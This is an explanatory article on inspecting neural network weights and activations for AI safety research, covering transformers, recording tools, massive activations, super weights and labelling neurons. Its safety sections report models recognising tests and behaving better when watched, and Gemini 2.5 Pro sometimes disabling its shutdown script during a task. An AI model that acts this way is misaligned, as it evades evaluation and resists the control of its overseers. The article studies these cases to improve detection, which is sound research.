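# Inspecting neural network weights and activations as a first step in AI safety research

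## What weights and activations are, and why researchers look at them first

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one simple operation. Each copy multiplies incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The stored numbers are the network's weights, also known as parameters. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using many examples, until the outputs are close to what the developers want. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output, which vary with the input. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks with billions or trillions of weights.

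Developers choose a neural network's architecture (the number of parts and how they are connected), its training data and its training procedure, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training produces those rules in the form of numbers. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, therefore have to work out what the network has learned to do and when it would do something else, which is rarely necessary with ordinary software. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for the answers inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* compares this to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs, and describes the core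 operation as loading a model, looking at its weights and activations, and editing them.

### Basic terms

A neuron takes in several numbers and gives out one:

h = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers and w is the list of the neuron's weights, one for each incoming number. The product w · x multiplies each incoming number by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b, which is also set by training, shifts the sum up or down, and so determines how large the weighted sum has to be before the neuron responds. The activation function f is a fixed nonlinear curve. The result h is the neuron's activation on that input.

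A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, attributes ReLU's popularity to its simplicity and its good results in practice. A chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step, so without a nonlinear function like ReLU, a deep network could compute only what one linear layer can.

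Neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer. Lecture notes from MIT give the formula for a layer as v' = ReLU(Av + b), where v is the list of inputs, v' is the list of outputs, each row of the matrix A holds one neuron's weights, and b holds the biases. The notes include the biases among the weights, as most people in the field do when they say that a model has so many billion weights.

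A unit is any part of a network that yields one number per input. Neurons are units, and so are directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations that a researcher treats as one quantity. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether an image contains a curve or a passage is in Hebrew. One neuron may carry a feature, or many may carry it together. Elsewhere in machine learning, "feature" usually means one of the input values, and the MIT notes call the input itself a feature vector. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also note this difference, and formally define a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Anyone can verify that a unit exists by looking at the code or the formula, but the claim that it carries a particular feature is an interpretation that needs evidence.

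### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose that x1 and x2 measure the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, and that a network has to report which half is brighter, with A for left and B for right. It has two neurons between input and output:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + 2x2)

From their activations it computes two scores:

A = 3h1 − h2

B = −h1 + 2h2

These scores, called logits, rank the possible outputs. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and course slides from Princeton give it as the standard last step for choosing among several classes. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probability of A is e^A / (e^A + e^B).

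| | Input (1, 0.5) | Input (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside h1 | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Activation h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum inside h2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 |
| Activation h2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Logit A | 3 | −1.5 |
| Logit B | −1 | 3 |
| Probability of A | about 0.98 | about 0.01 |

The weights are the same in both columns, and only the activations change. On the first picture, h1 is active, h2 is inactive, and the network answers A. On the second, the pattern reverses and the network answers B. The margin between the answers, A − B, equals 4h1 − 3h2. This combination of activations is a direction, and it determines every answer this network gives.

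Algebra on the weights can also predict the network's answers for pictures that nobody has tried. Where both neurons are active, substituting their formulas into 4h1 − 3h2 gives 11x1 − 10x2 − 2, so the network answers A only if 11x1 is greater than 10x2 + 2. The picture (0.5, 0.4) fails this condition, since 5.5 is less than 6, so the network answers B even though the left half is brighter. Testing the two pictures in the table did not reveal this error, because the network answered both correctly.

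### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers, which repeat the same kind of neuron many times and add a way to move information between words. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small by today's standards, so its numbers are convenient to use as an example.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a large table of weights called the embedding. In GPT-2 XL, each vector has 1,600 entries. The token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model updates at each position in the text. Each later layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the layer outputs so far.

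Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It combines information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers often call the proportions "attention weights", but in the terms used here they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every text.

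A layer of neurons, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows attention and works on each position separately. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all. Each neuron uses its input weights to compute an activation from the stream. It then adds that activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Researchers can therefore study two sets of weights for each neuron, one that determines when it responds and one that determines what it contributes. Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a smooth curve. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole of the neuron. The two poles can respond to quite different texts.

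Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. In most current models, each attention layer and each neuron layer works from a rescaled copy of the stream, and the model rescales the stream once more at the end. A given addition to the stream therefore has less effect when the rest of the stream is large. This makes the raw size of an activation an uncertain guide to its importance.

The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 XL. Each logit is a weighted sum, like A and B in the two-neuron network. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, a sampling step picks the next token, and the model repeats the procedure with that token added to the end of the text.

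### Why the work usually starts here

A model's weights and architecture determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token after any text. Apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, chance enters only when the sampling step picks a token. So if a model is capable of a behaviour that no test has brought out, the cause is already present in its stored weights.

Anyone who has the model can also get these numbers easily. A few lines of code can copy any activation while the model runs, without disturbing the computation, and the same text will produce the same activations each time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared this with neuroscience when it presented its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, which no one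 can do with a brain. David Bau, who studies the internal mechanisms of networks at Northeastern University, said in a 2026 conversation with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists may need five years to examine a handful of neurons in mice, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within a few minutes. Bau calls this an embarrassment of data, and the hard part is sifting through it.

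Bau asks two questions about any pattern of activations: what information it holds, and what the network uses that information for. A network can hold information without using it. If we add a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), to the two-neuron network and set its output weights to zero, its activation exactly records the total brightness of the picture, as anyone can discover by comparing h3 with the pictures. Yet the network doesn't use this information, because h3 has no effect on either logit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods along a similar line, between those that observe a network as it runs and those that alter it to see what changes. Observation can answer Bau's first question, but the second generally requires causal tests, in which a researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output.

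Neurons are practical units to study because they are already part of the network. Other tools need preparation. For instance, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, must first be trained on labelled examples. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, recall that neurons were the first units used to interpret deep networks. Much of the field later gave them up, largely because many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, that is, to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Since October 2026, several researchers have argued for returning to neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, holds that a network's own neurons are legible enough to study directly, without first training a second model to untangle them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*,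 reach a similar view by looking at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output.

This research requires access to a model's internals. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. For most of the strongest commercial models, outsiders can send text and read the output, but only the company's staff and chosen partners can see the activations.

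### The safety argument

Safety researchers also look at weights and activations because tests of behaviour can miss serious failures. A text of only twenty tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 different forms, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which discusses the company's GPT-6.2 models, accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible and warns that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 independent conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, but a service that handles a billion conversations should expect it about a thousand times.

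Tests can also fail to distinguish two models. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that systems can be equally competent by different means. For example, a rival to the brightness network could have one neuron, g = ReLU(x1), and the logits A = 4g − 3 and B = 0. On the picture (1, 0.5), logit A is 1, so the answer is A. On (0.5, 1), logit A is −1, so the answer is B. The rival gives the same answers as the first network on both test pictures, but it checks only whether the left half is bright. On the picture (1, 2), the first network correctly answers B and the rival answers A.

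One more test would have exposed the rival, and in most engineering the sensible response to this kind of problem is to test more. The argument for looking inside the model is stronger where more testing does not help. The testers may never think of the decisive input. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and then more tests of the same kind repeat the error. A model that behaves well because it has acquired the intended aims would produce the same record as one that behaves well because it has noticed the test. OpenAI reports that the resulting bias can run in an unexpected direction. In one of its studies, models with a high rate of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the purpose of a test) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests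 were still partly informative.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect everything the network computes. Bau considers it well worth reading but regards it as one more output of the network. Developers train models to avoid offensive or biased text, which may keep such content out of the written reasoning but leave it in the computation. A model may also use ordinary words with unusual meanings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects the outputs and written reasoning of more capable models to reveal less, because these models will do more of their work without putting it into words. Anthropic and OpenAI have both already seen signs of this in recent models. If Lindsey is right, activations will become a more important source of evidence as models improve.

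The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to use the structure inside a model to estimate risks that testing cannot measure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this would work. Researchers would watch a model during training and detect structure as it forms. They would use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves, then combine the estimate with a description of the inputs the model will meet. This would let them calculate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if that failure never occurred in a sample. Developers could then train the model to lower that probability. This is still a plan, and Winer lists what it still needs.

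### The case for starting with a question

Researchers can see every number in a network and still not understand its behaviour. When Anthropic presented its 2023 work, it said that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs but not why that arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information but, as lists of raw numbers, opaque to a human reader. Even the two-neuron network shows why. The activation h1 equals 1 on the picture (1, 0.5), where the left half is brighter and the network answers A, and also on (2, 2.5), where the right half is brighter and the network answers B. A reader who sees only h1 cannot tell these cases apart. A language model presents the same problem with hundreds of thousands of neurons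 or more, and its inputs are texts, which cannot be reduced to two measurements.

Understanding one part of a network also doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict how the whole will behave. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, an October 2026 article on Cammarata's essay, Neel Nanda doubts that anyone can be sure they have the complete picture. A neuron that seems to detect pointed objects could play a different role when it fires together with another neuron. This objection applies particularly to safety claims, because showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism requires accounting for all of its parts and their combinations.

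Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which in 2025 gave up the goal of complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues advise researchers to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a proxy task (an objective test on current models that tracks progress on the problem), and try the simplest methods first, whether or not those methods examine the model's internals. The advice comes partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The team spent much of 2024 on them and made the rewriting more accurate, but learned little about what the tool was good for. It concluded that proxy tasks would have shown this sooner.

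In their example of a question that could be answered without examining internals, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems on a computer where it could disable the script that would shut it down, and it sometimes did. The team wanted to know whether this was a real attempt to resist control. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They then changed the instructions to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. The team ended the investigation there. Methods that work on the internals of so large a model would have taken far more effort, since activations are easy to record but often hard to interpret.

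The shutdown case succeeded because the model's written reasoning pointed to the right explanation, and Lindsey's concern is that this will happen less often. Nanda and colleagues also give an example in which behaviour alone was misleading. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0% in the company's tests because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The method was crude, and Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the direction was the difference in activations between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user. He adds that the ambitious work on reverse engineering had contributed nothing to it. The researchers needed the model's internals to answer a question about its behaviour,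 but they did not need to know how it recognised a test.

Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. One commenter on the post by Nanda and colleagues objected that choosing work by its expected payoff steers people away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have forecast how theirs would be used. Nanda and colleagues reply that this may be true. They disagree among themselves about how much open-ended work the field should do, but they want some to continue, with a check every couple of weeks on whether it is leading anywhere. Cammarata's case for neurons came from many months of studying neurons and circuits, and might not have emerged if he had been strictly required to start from a safety problem.

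Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. It used to aim for a full account of a model's internal mechanisms. Lindsey now prioritises work that can help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. Both tasks start from a model's actual or possible behaviour, but Lindsey expects to rely on activations more than before because they may be the only evidence of reasoning that a model does not write down.

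## Recording activations and checking the first numbers

### Choosing a model

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights and runs on a laptop. An experiment on it takes seconds, so mistakes are quick to correct. But a model this small can't carry out a long task or recognise a safety test, so it can't help to explain those behaviours. Larger models need more hardware. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, 8 billion weights fill 16 GB of memory before the model processes any text. A trillion weights fill 2,000 GB, which takes many GPUs (the chips that run most neural networks) working together. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire contrasts the one-layer, 512-neuron transformer in Anthropic's 2023 paper with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. Goodfire modified an inference server, software that runs a model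 quickly for many requests at once, and used it to apply standard techniques to Kimi in one overnight run.

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further into a chat model that answers requests. Refusals and behaviour under test come largely from the second stage, so researchers studying safety usually need a chat model. Base models are simpler to use because they accept any text without special formatting. If a developer has published both, researchers can compare them neuron by neuron, because the further training changes the weights but normally not the architecture.

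A company's closed model may be more capable than any open-weight model, but outsiders can't check experiments on its internals by repeating them.

### Choosing where to record

The residual stream is the most compact place to record activations, with one vector per token at each depth. Its entries have no nonlinearity of their own, so researchers usually look for directions in it and pay less attention to single entries.

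For each neuron, a researcher can record the sum before the nonlinearity or the activation after it. Later layers receive the activation, but the sum also shows how far the neuron was from responding. In the two-neuron brightness network, the second picture gave h1 a sum of −0.5 and an activation of 0, and a sum of −50 would have given the same activation. For a gated neuron, a researcher can record the two weighted sums and the product that the model passes on. The sums help explain why the product is large or has a particular sign.

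Attention patterns, the proportions that each head computes, record where a head collected information but leave open what the information was.

### Hooks and tools

A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to one part of a model, such as the neurons in layer 6. When the model runs on a text and finishes computing that part, the software passes the resulting numbers to the function, which copies them to memory. If the function returns different numbers, the model continues with those instead, so researchers can also use hooks for causal tests. With a ten-token prompt, a hook on the residual stream of GPT-2 small records a table of 10 rows and 768 columns.

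PyTorch, the programming library behind most of this research, has built-in hooks, but model developers name and arrange the parts of their models differently. TransformerLens gives the parts uniform names, and one command runs the model on a text and returns the logits and a cache of activations. Older versions fitted every supported architecture into a single transformer implementation, so adding new models was slow and any discrepancy from the original model could cause bugs. Since version 3.0, which Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the tool wraps the original model from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. When version 3.0 was released in April 2026, Larson was still working out how to load models across several GPUs or in compressed form.

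The second widely used tool, nnsight, lets researchers write ordinary code that uses a layer's output before the model has run, then executes that code when the model reaches the layer. It works with any PyTorch model, including a newly invented one. It can also send the same code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). Researchers who use NDIF do not need expensive hardware, but they depend on the service and on the models it hosts.

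Speed matters more for bulk recording. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a tool built on a fast inference server, with 34 standard places to read or change activations. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's software on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Lin also created Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse recordings without writing code. Each unit has a page showing the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more likely and how often it is active. Visitors can also test the unit on their own text. The site holds more than five terabytes of data and covers dozens of models, including GPT-2 small and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Much of the catalogue consists of sparse autoencoder features, and visitors can view only units that someone has already processed. The site is a good place to form a first idea, which a researcher can then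 test with TransformerLens or nnsight.

### How much to store

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Recording every one of them over a million tokens, at two bytes a value, takes 36,864 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes, or about 74 GB. A million tokens is only about ten novels' worth of text. The total depends heavily on where the researcher records:

| What to record in GPT-2 small | Values per token | Storage per million tokens |
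|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 768 | 1.5 GB |
| Residual stream after all 12 layers | 9,216 | 18 GB |
| All neurons | 36,864 | 74 GB |
| All attention patterns, texts of 1,024 tokens | 147,456 | 295 GB |

About half of the attention values are zeros, because no position can attend to later ones. The number of attention values also grows with the length of the texts, since each token has one for every position. In GPT-2 XL, storing the neuron activations alone would take 614 GB.

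Researchers therefore rarely keep every activation. They process the text in batches, update a few summaries for each unit and discard the raw values. Typical summaries are the mean, the spread, a histogram, the share of tokens on which the unit is active, and the texts with the highest activations. Keeping the top 20 activations of every neuron in GPT-2 small, with a four-byte number to locate each token, takes less than 5 MB. It also helps to keep a random sample of other activations, because a unit's highest activations may not be typical. Researchers can safely discard the rest if they keep the model version, the text and the settings, because they can then recompute the same activations.

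### Checks before any interpretation

An error in the recording can look like a discovery about the model, so several checks come first.

The researcher runs the same text through the original model and the hooked model and compares the logits, which should match except for tiny rounding differences. TransformerLens 3.0 includes a suite that makes this comparison for each architecture. The check is worthwhile even with established software, because Lin found incorrect outputs in several other tools while validating interp-engine on more than 50 models. Matching logits don't prove that the hook is in the right place, so the researcher can also set the recorded activations to zero and confirm that the output changes.

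Some tools also rewrite the weights when they load a model. For example, they may multiply the fixed scales of a normalisation step into the next weight matrix. The model's probabilities stay the same, but the intermediate activations change. According to its migration guide, TransformerLens did this by default in older versions, but version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user asks for the old processing. Two people can therefore record different values from the same model and text without either making a mistake. One of the optional steps also shifts all the logits by the same amount. This doesn't change the probabilities after softmax, so in that case the comparison should use probabilities rather than logits.

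The next check is the text the model actually received. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens marking the start of each turn. Without the template, a chat model may behave more like a base model. Many models were also trained with a special token at the start of the text, and software can easily leave it out or add it twice. Researchers can usually catch these mistakes by converting the token numbers back into text, special tokens included, and reading the result.

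Padding causes a less visible error. To process several texts together, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens until all have the same length, and the model may compute activations for these tokens too. If one text has 20 tokens and another has 100, 80 of the 200 positions are padding, so 40% of the values in an average over all positions come from dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, the last position in the recording may hold a dummy token where the researcher expects the last word.

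Finally, many people run large models in quantised form, storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, had to do this for part of their evaluation because an 8-billion-parameter model needed 17 GB at normal precision, which left too little room on a 22 GB GPU. Quantisation changes activations, usually slightly but sometimes badly. Researchers can check whether a conclusion still holds by repeating a sample of the work at full precision.

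### Massive activations and super weights

A natural first plot shows the size of every entry of the residual stream at every token. In most language models, the plot is almost flat except for a few very large spikes, often at the first token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) named and measured these spikes in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Only four of about 40,000 activations were massive, loosely defined as having a size above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. They occurred in two fixed entries of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly after the second layer and stayed almost constant until near the end of the model.

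The team then changed these four values at the layer where they first appear. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among 5 equally likely tokens. Setting the four values to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to infinity on a standard text collection and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four values of ordinary size did no damage. Setting the massive activations to their average over many texts also did no damage, even though this removed any information they carried about the current text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work like biases, constants that the model needs but that don't vary with the input.

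Tokens with massive activations also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of what the sinks mean. A head's attention proportions have to add up to one, so even when no token has useful information for the head, its attention has to go somewhere, and a sink is a harmless place for it.

A single weight can matter just as much. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one weight in Llama-7B, which connects neuron 7,003 of an early layer to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, including some larger than this one, reduced accuracy only to 69.2%. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the single weight zeroed,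 the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Super weights and massive activations are closely linked. Removing the super weight shrank Llama-7B's massive activation by 75%. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight feeds entry 2,533 of the stream, one of the two entries where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. But when Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and restored the massive activation by hand, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

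Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, so Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt and looked for a layer in which one neuron's activation and one entry of the layer's output were both extreme. The weight connecting that neuron to that entry is the candidate. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with the published positions and found the same collapse in all five models they tried. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights of the same type, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this goes further than their evidence. They did not apply the spike method to those five models, so the experiment confirms that size is a poor guide to finding super weights, but the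 models could still have them elsewhere. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which studies models that divide their neuron layers into many "experts", reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

### What causes massive activations

Work from 2025 and 2026 traces the spikes to early neuron layers. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early layers add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them forward, and one or a few late layers cancel them by adding nearly opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the spikes to a single layer and attributes them to that layer's normalisation and neuron weights together.

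Gated neurons help explain the size of the jump. If one incoming number t is much larger than the others, both of the neuron's weighted sums grow roughly in proportion to t. When the gate is open, their product grows roughly as t², so doubling t roughly quadruples the neuron's output.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified such an input in six models from four families. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is entry 894 of the normalised vector that enters the second neuron layer. In one random sequence of tokens, this entry was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the four others, and only the first token developed massive activations. When the researchers fed the layer random numbers and moved the largest one into entry 894, massive activations of up to about 400 appeared. None appeared when they moved the largest number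 into entry 0 or 1,742. Nearly all of the effect passes through one neuron, number 1,417, whose output weights are large in the same few entries as the massive activations.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues had explained this step slightly differently. They argued that the gate's smooth curve leaves a spike token's values almost unchanged, and that the layer amplifies any input that points in a particular direction. Mao and colleagues found that the first claim approximately holds in only one of their six models. Their test with random numbers is strong evidence about what sets off the layer, but it doesn't explain why the first token arrives with a large value in the decisive entry.

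The earlier paper offers an explanation for this. The first token has no predecessors, so it can attend only to itself, and attention applies the same linear step to it in every text. This step moves almost any token towards the triggering direction. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can reach a similar state because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) emphasises that first tokens and later ones develop massive activations through different computations.

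Normalisation links the spikes to attention sinks. The usual method divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all the entries. In a vector of 4,096 entries with one value of 2,622 and the rest at 0.2, the large value becomes 64 and the others become about 0.005. All tokens with the same spikes therefore look nearly identical to the next layer, whatever words they represent. Attention heads can use this constant vector as a fixed place to put unneeded attention.

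Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, to find out whether models need either phenomenon. Some of their results are below. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each layer's computation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
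| Attention with a gate that depends on the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation removed most of the spike but left the sinks in place. Training only on late positions reduced the sinks and made the spike ten times larger. Perplexity barely changed in either case. So a model can work without massive activations if it is trained without them, although removing them from a trained model ruins its performance.

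### How they distort averages and similarities

If an entry of the stream has an activation of 2,622 at one token of a 100-token passage and 0.2 at the other 99, the mean is about 26, more than a hundred times the typical value, while the median is still 0.2.

Massive activations can also distort the difference between two averages. In LLaMA2-7B, a text with a full stop or line break has two more massive activations than a text without one, each about 480 or more. If a researcher compares 100-token prompts with and without a full stop, the averages can differ by about 5 in two entries of the stream, where ordinary activations are around 0.2. A direction computed by subtracting one average from the other, as in the test-recognition experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could then mostly reflect punctuation.

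Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, can be badly misleading when one entry is much larger than the rest. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, suppose two vectors of 4,096 entries both have the value 2,622 in the same position, and every other entry is 0.2 in one vector and −0.2 in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.99995, even though they disagree in 4,095 entries.

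The same outliers make quantisation harder. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so if software spaces them evenly from 0 to 2,622, neighbouring levels are about 10 apart and every activation near 0.2 rounds to zero. Yu and colleagues found that even simple rounding works much better when the software stores the few extreme values separately at higher precision.

For most analyses, researchers can leave out the first token, report medians alongside means, and repeat each similarity calculation without the two or three largest entries of the stream. If the result changes a lot, the outliers were producing it. The massive activations have to stay in place while the model runs, because everything else it computes depends on them, so these exclusions apply only to the analysis.

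## Working out what one unit responds to

With reliable recordings, a researcher can pick one unit and look at which inputs activate it. Researchers start with the inputs that produce the highest activations, because these are quick to collect and often have something obvious in common. They spend most of the remaining effort testing whether the unit responds to that common feature or to something else.

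### Forming a hypothesis

The researcher runs the model on a large, varied collection of texts and keeps the roughly 20 tokens that activate the unit most, each with the words around it. Keeping only one token per document prevents a repetitive document from filling the list. The earlier words matter as much as the token itself, because attention can bring in information from anywhere before it.

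EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". All of its top examples contain "stop", so an obvious label is "the word 'stop'". This is too broad because it also covers "bus stop" and "please stop", which don't activate the unit. If "don't" comes before "stop" in every top example, the researcher may choose "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

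Top examples come from only one end of the activation range, so the researcher next divides the activations into bands, from the highest down to zero, and reads a few random examples from each. If the examples stop fitting the label halfway down, the label describes only the unit's strongest responses. For a gated neuron, the researcher also lists the most negative activations and forms a separate hypothesis about them. GPT-2's neurons aren't gated, and their activations never fall below about −0.17, so their negative activations matter much less.

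The hypothesis about what a unit responds to should be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. "'Stop' after a negated verb" is specific enough because it predicts which token will activate the unit and which similar tokens won't, while "something to do with instructions" fits almost any passage after the fact.

### Testing the hypothesis on new text

The researcher then writes new sentences that differ in one respect at a time. The "stop" unit should activate on "They don't stop at weekends" and "They won't stop at weekends", but not on "They stop at weekends" or "They don't rest at weekends". If it also activates on "They never stop at weekends", the label needs to cover more kinds of negation.

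The sentences that should not activate the unit need the most thought. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for neurons that carry known features, and discuss the feature "is a politician". A good test for this feature contrasts politicians with both other people and other political text. A neuron that responds to all political content will pass if the only contrast is with other people's names, and a neuron that responds to any person will pass if the only contrast is with random words.

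Test sentences written by researchers show whether the unit responds to the concept in the label. They are much worse at showing what else activates it, because researchers write the sentences that the label brings to mind. So the last step uses held-out text, which was not used to form the hypothesis. Someone marks where the label applies without seeing the activations, and the researcher compares the marks with the recorded activations.

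### When twenty good examples mislead

Suppose the label is "names of chemicals" and the held-out text has a million tokens. Names of chemicals occur 2,000 times. The unit is active 1,500 times, and 300 of those are on names of chemicals. The 20 highest activations all fit the label.

Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the unit:

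precision = 300 / 1,500 = 20%

recall = 300 / 2,000 = 15%

So four out of five activations have nothing to do with chemicals, and the unit misses 85% of the chemical names. The top 20 can still be perfect, because they are little more than 1% of the activations. The numbers might break down like this:

| Activations, by size | Tokens | On names of chemicals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 98 | 98% |
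| Middle | 400 | 150 | 38% |
| Lowest | 1,000 | 52 | 5% |
| All | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |

The label has some basis. If the unit had no connection with chemicals, only about three of its activations would fall on chemical names by chance, but about 300 do. Still, someone who used the unit as a chemical detector would be badly misled. Counting only the 100 highest activations raises precision to 98% but cuts recall to 4.9%, so both figures mean little unless the researcher also reports the threshold.

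Comparing precision with recall suggests how to revise the label. Gurnee and colleagues take low precision with high recall as a sign that the neurons respond to something more general than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the neurons respond to something more specific, such as French nouns when the label is "French". Here both are low, so the unit may respond to only some chemical names and also to other things.

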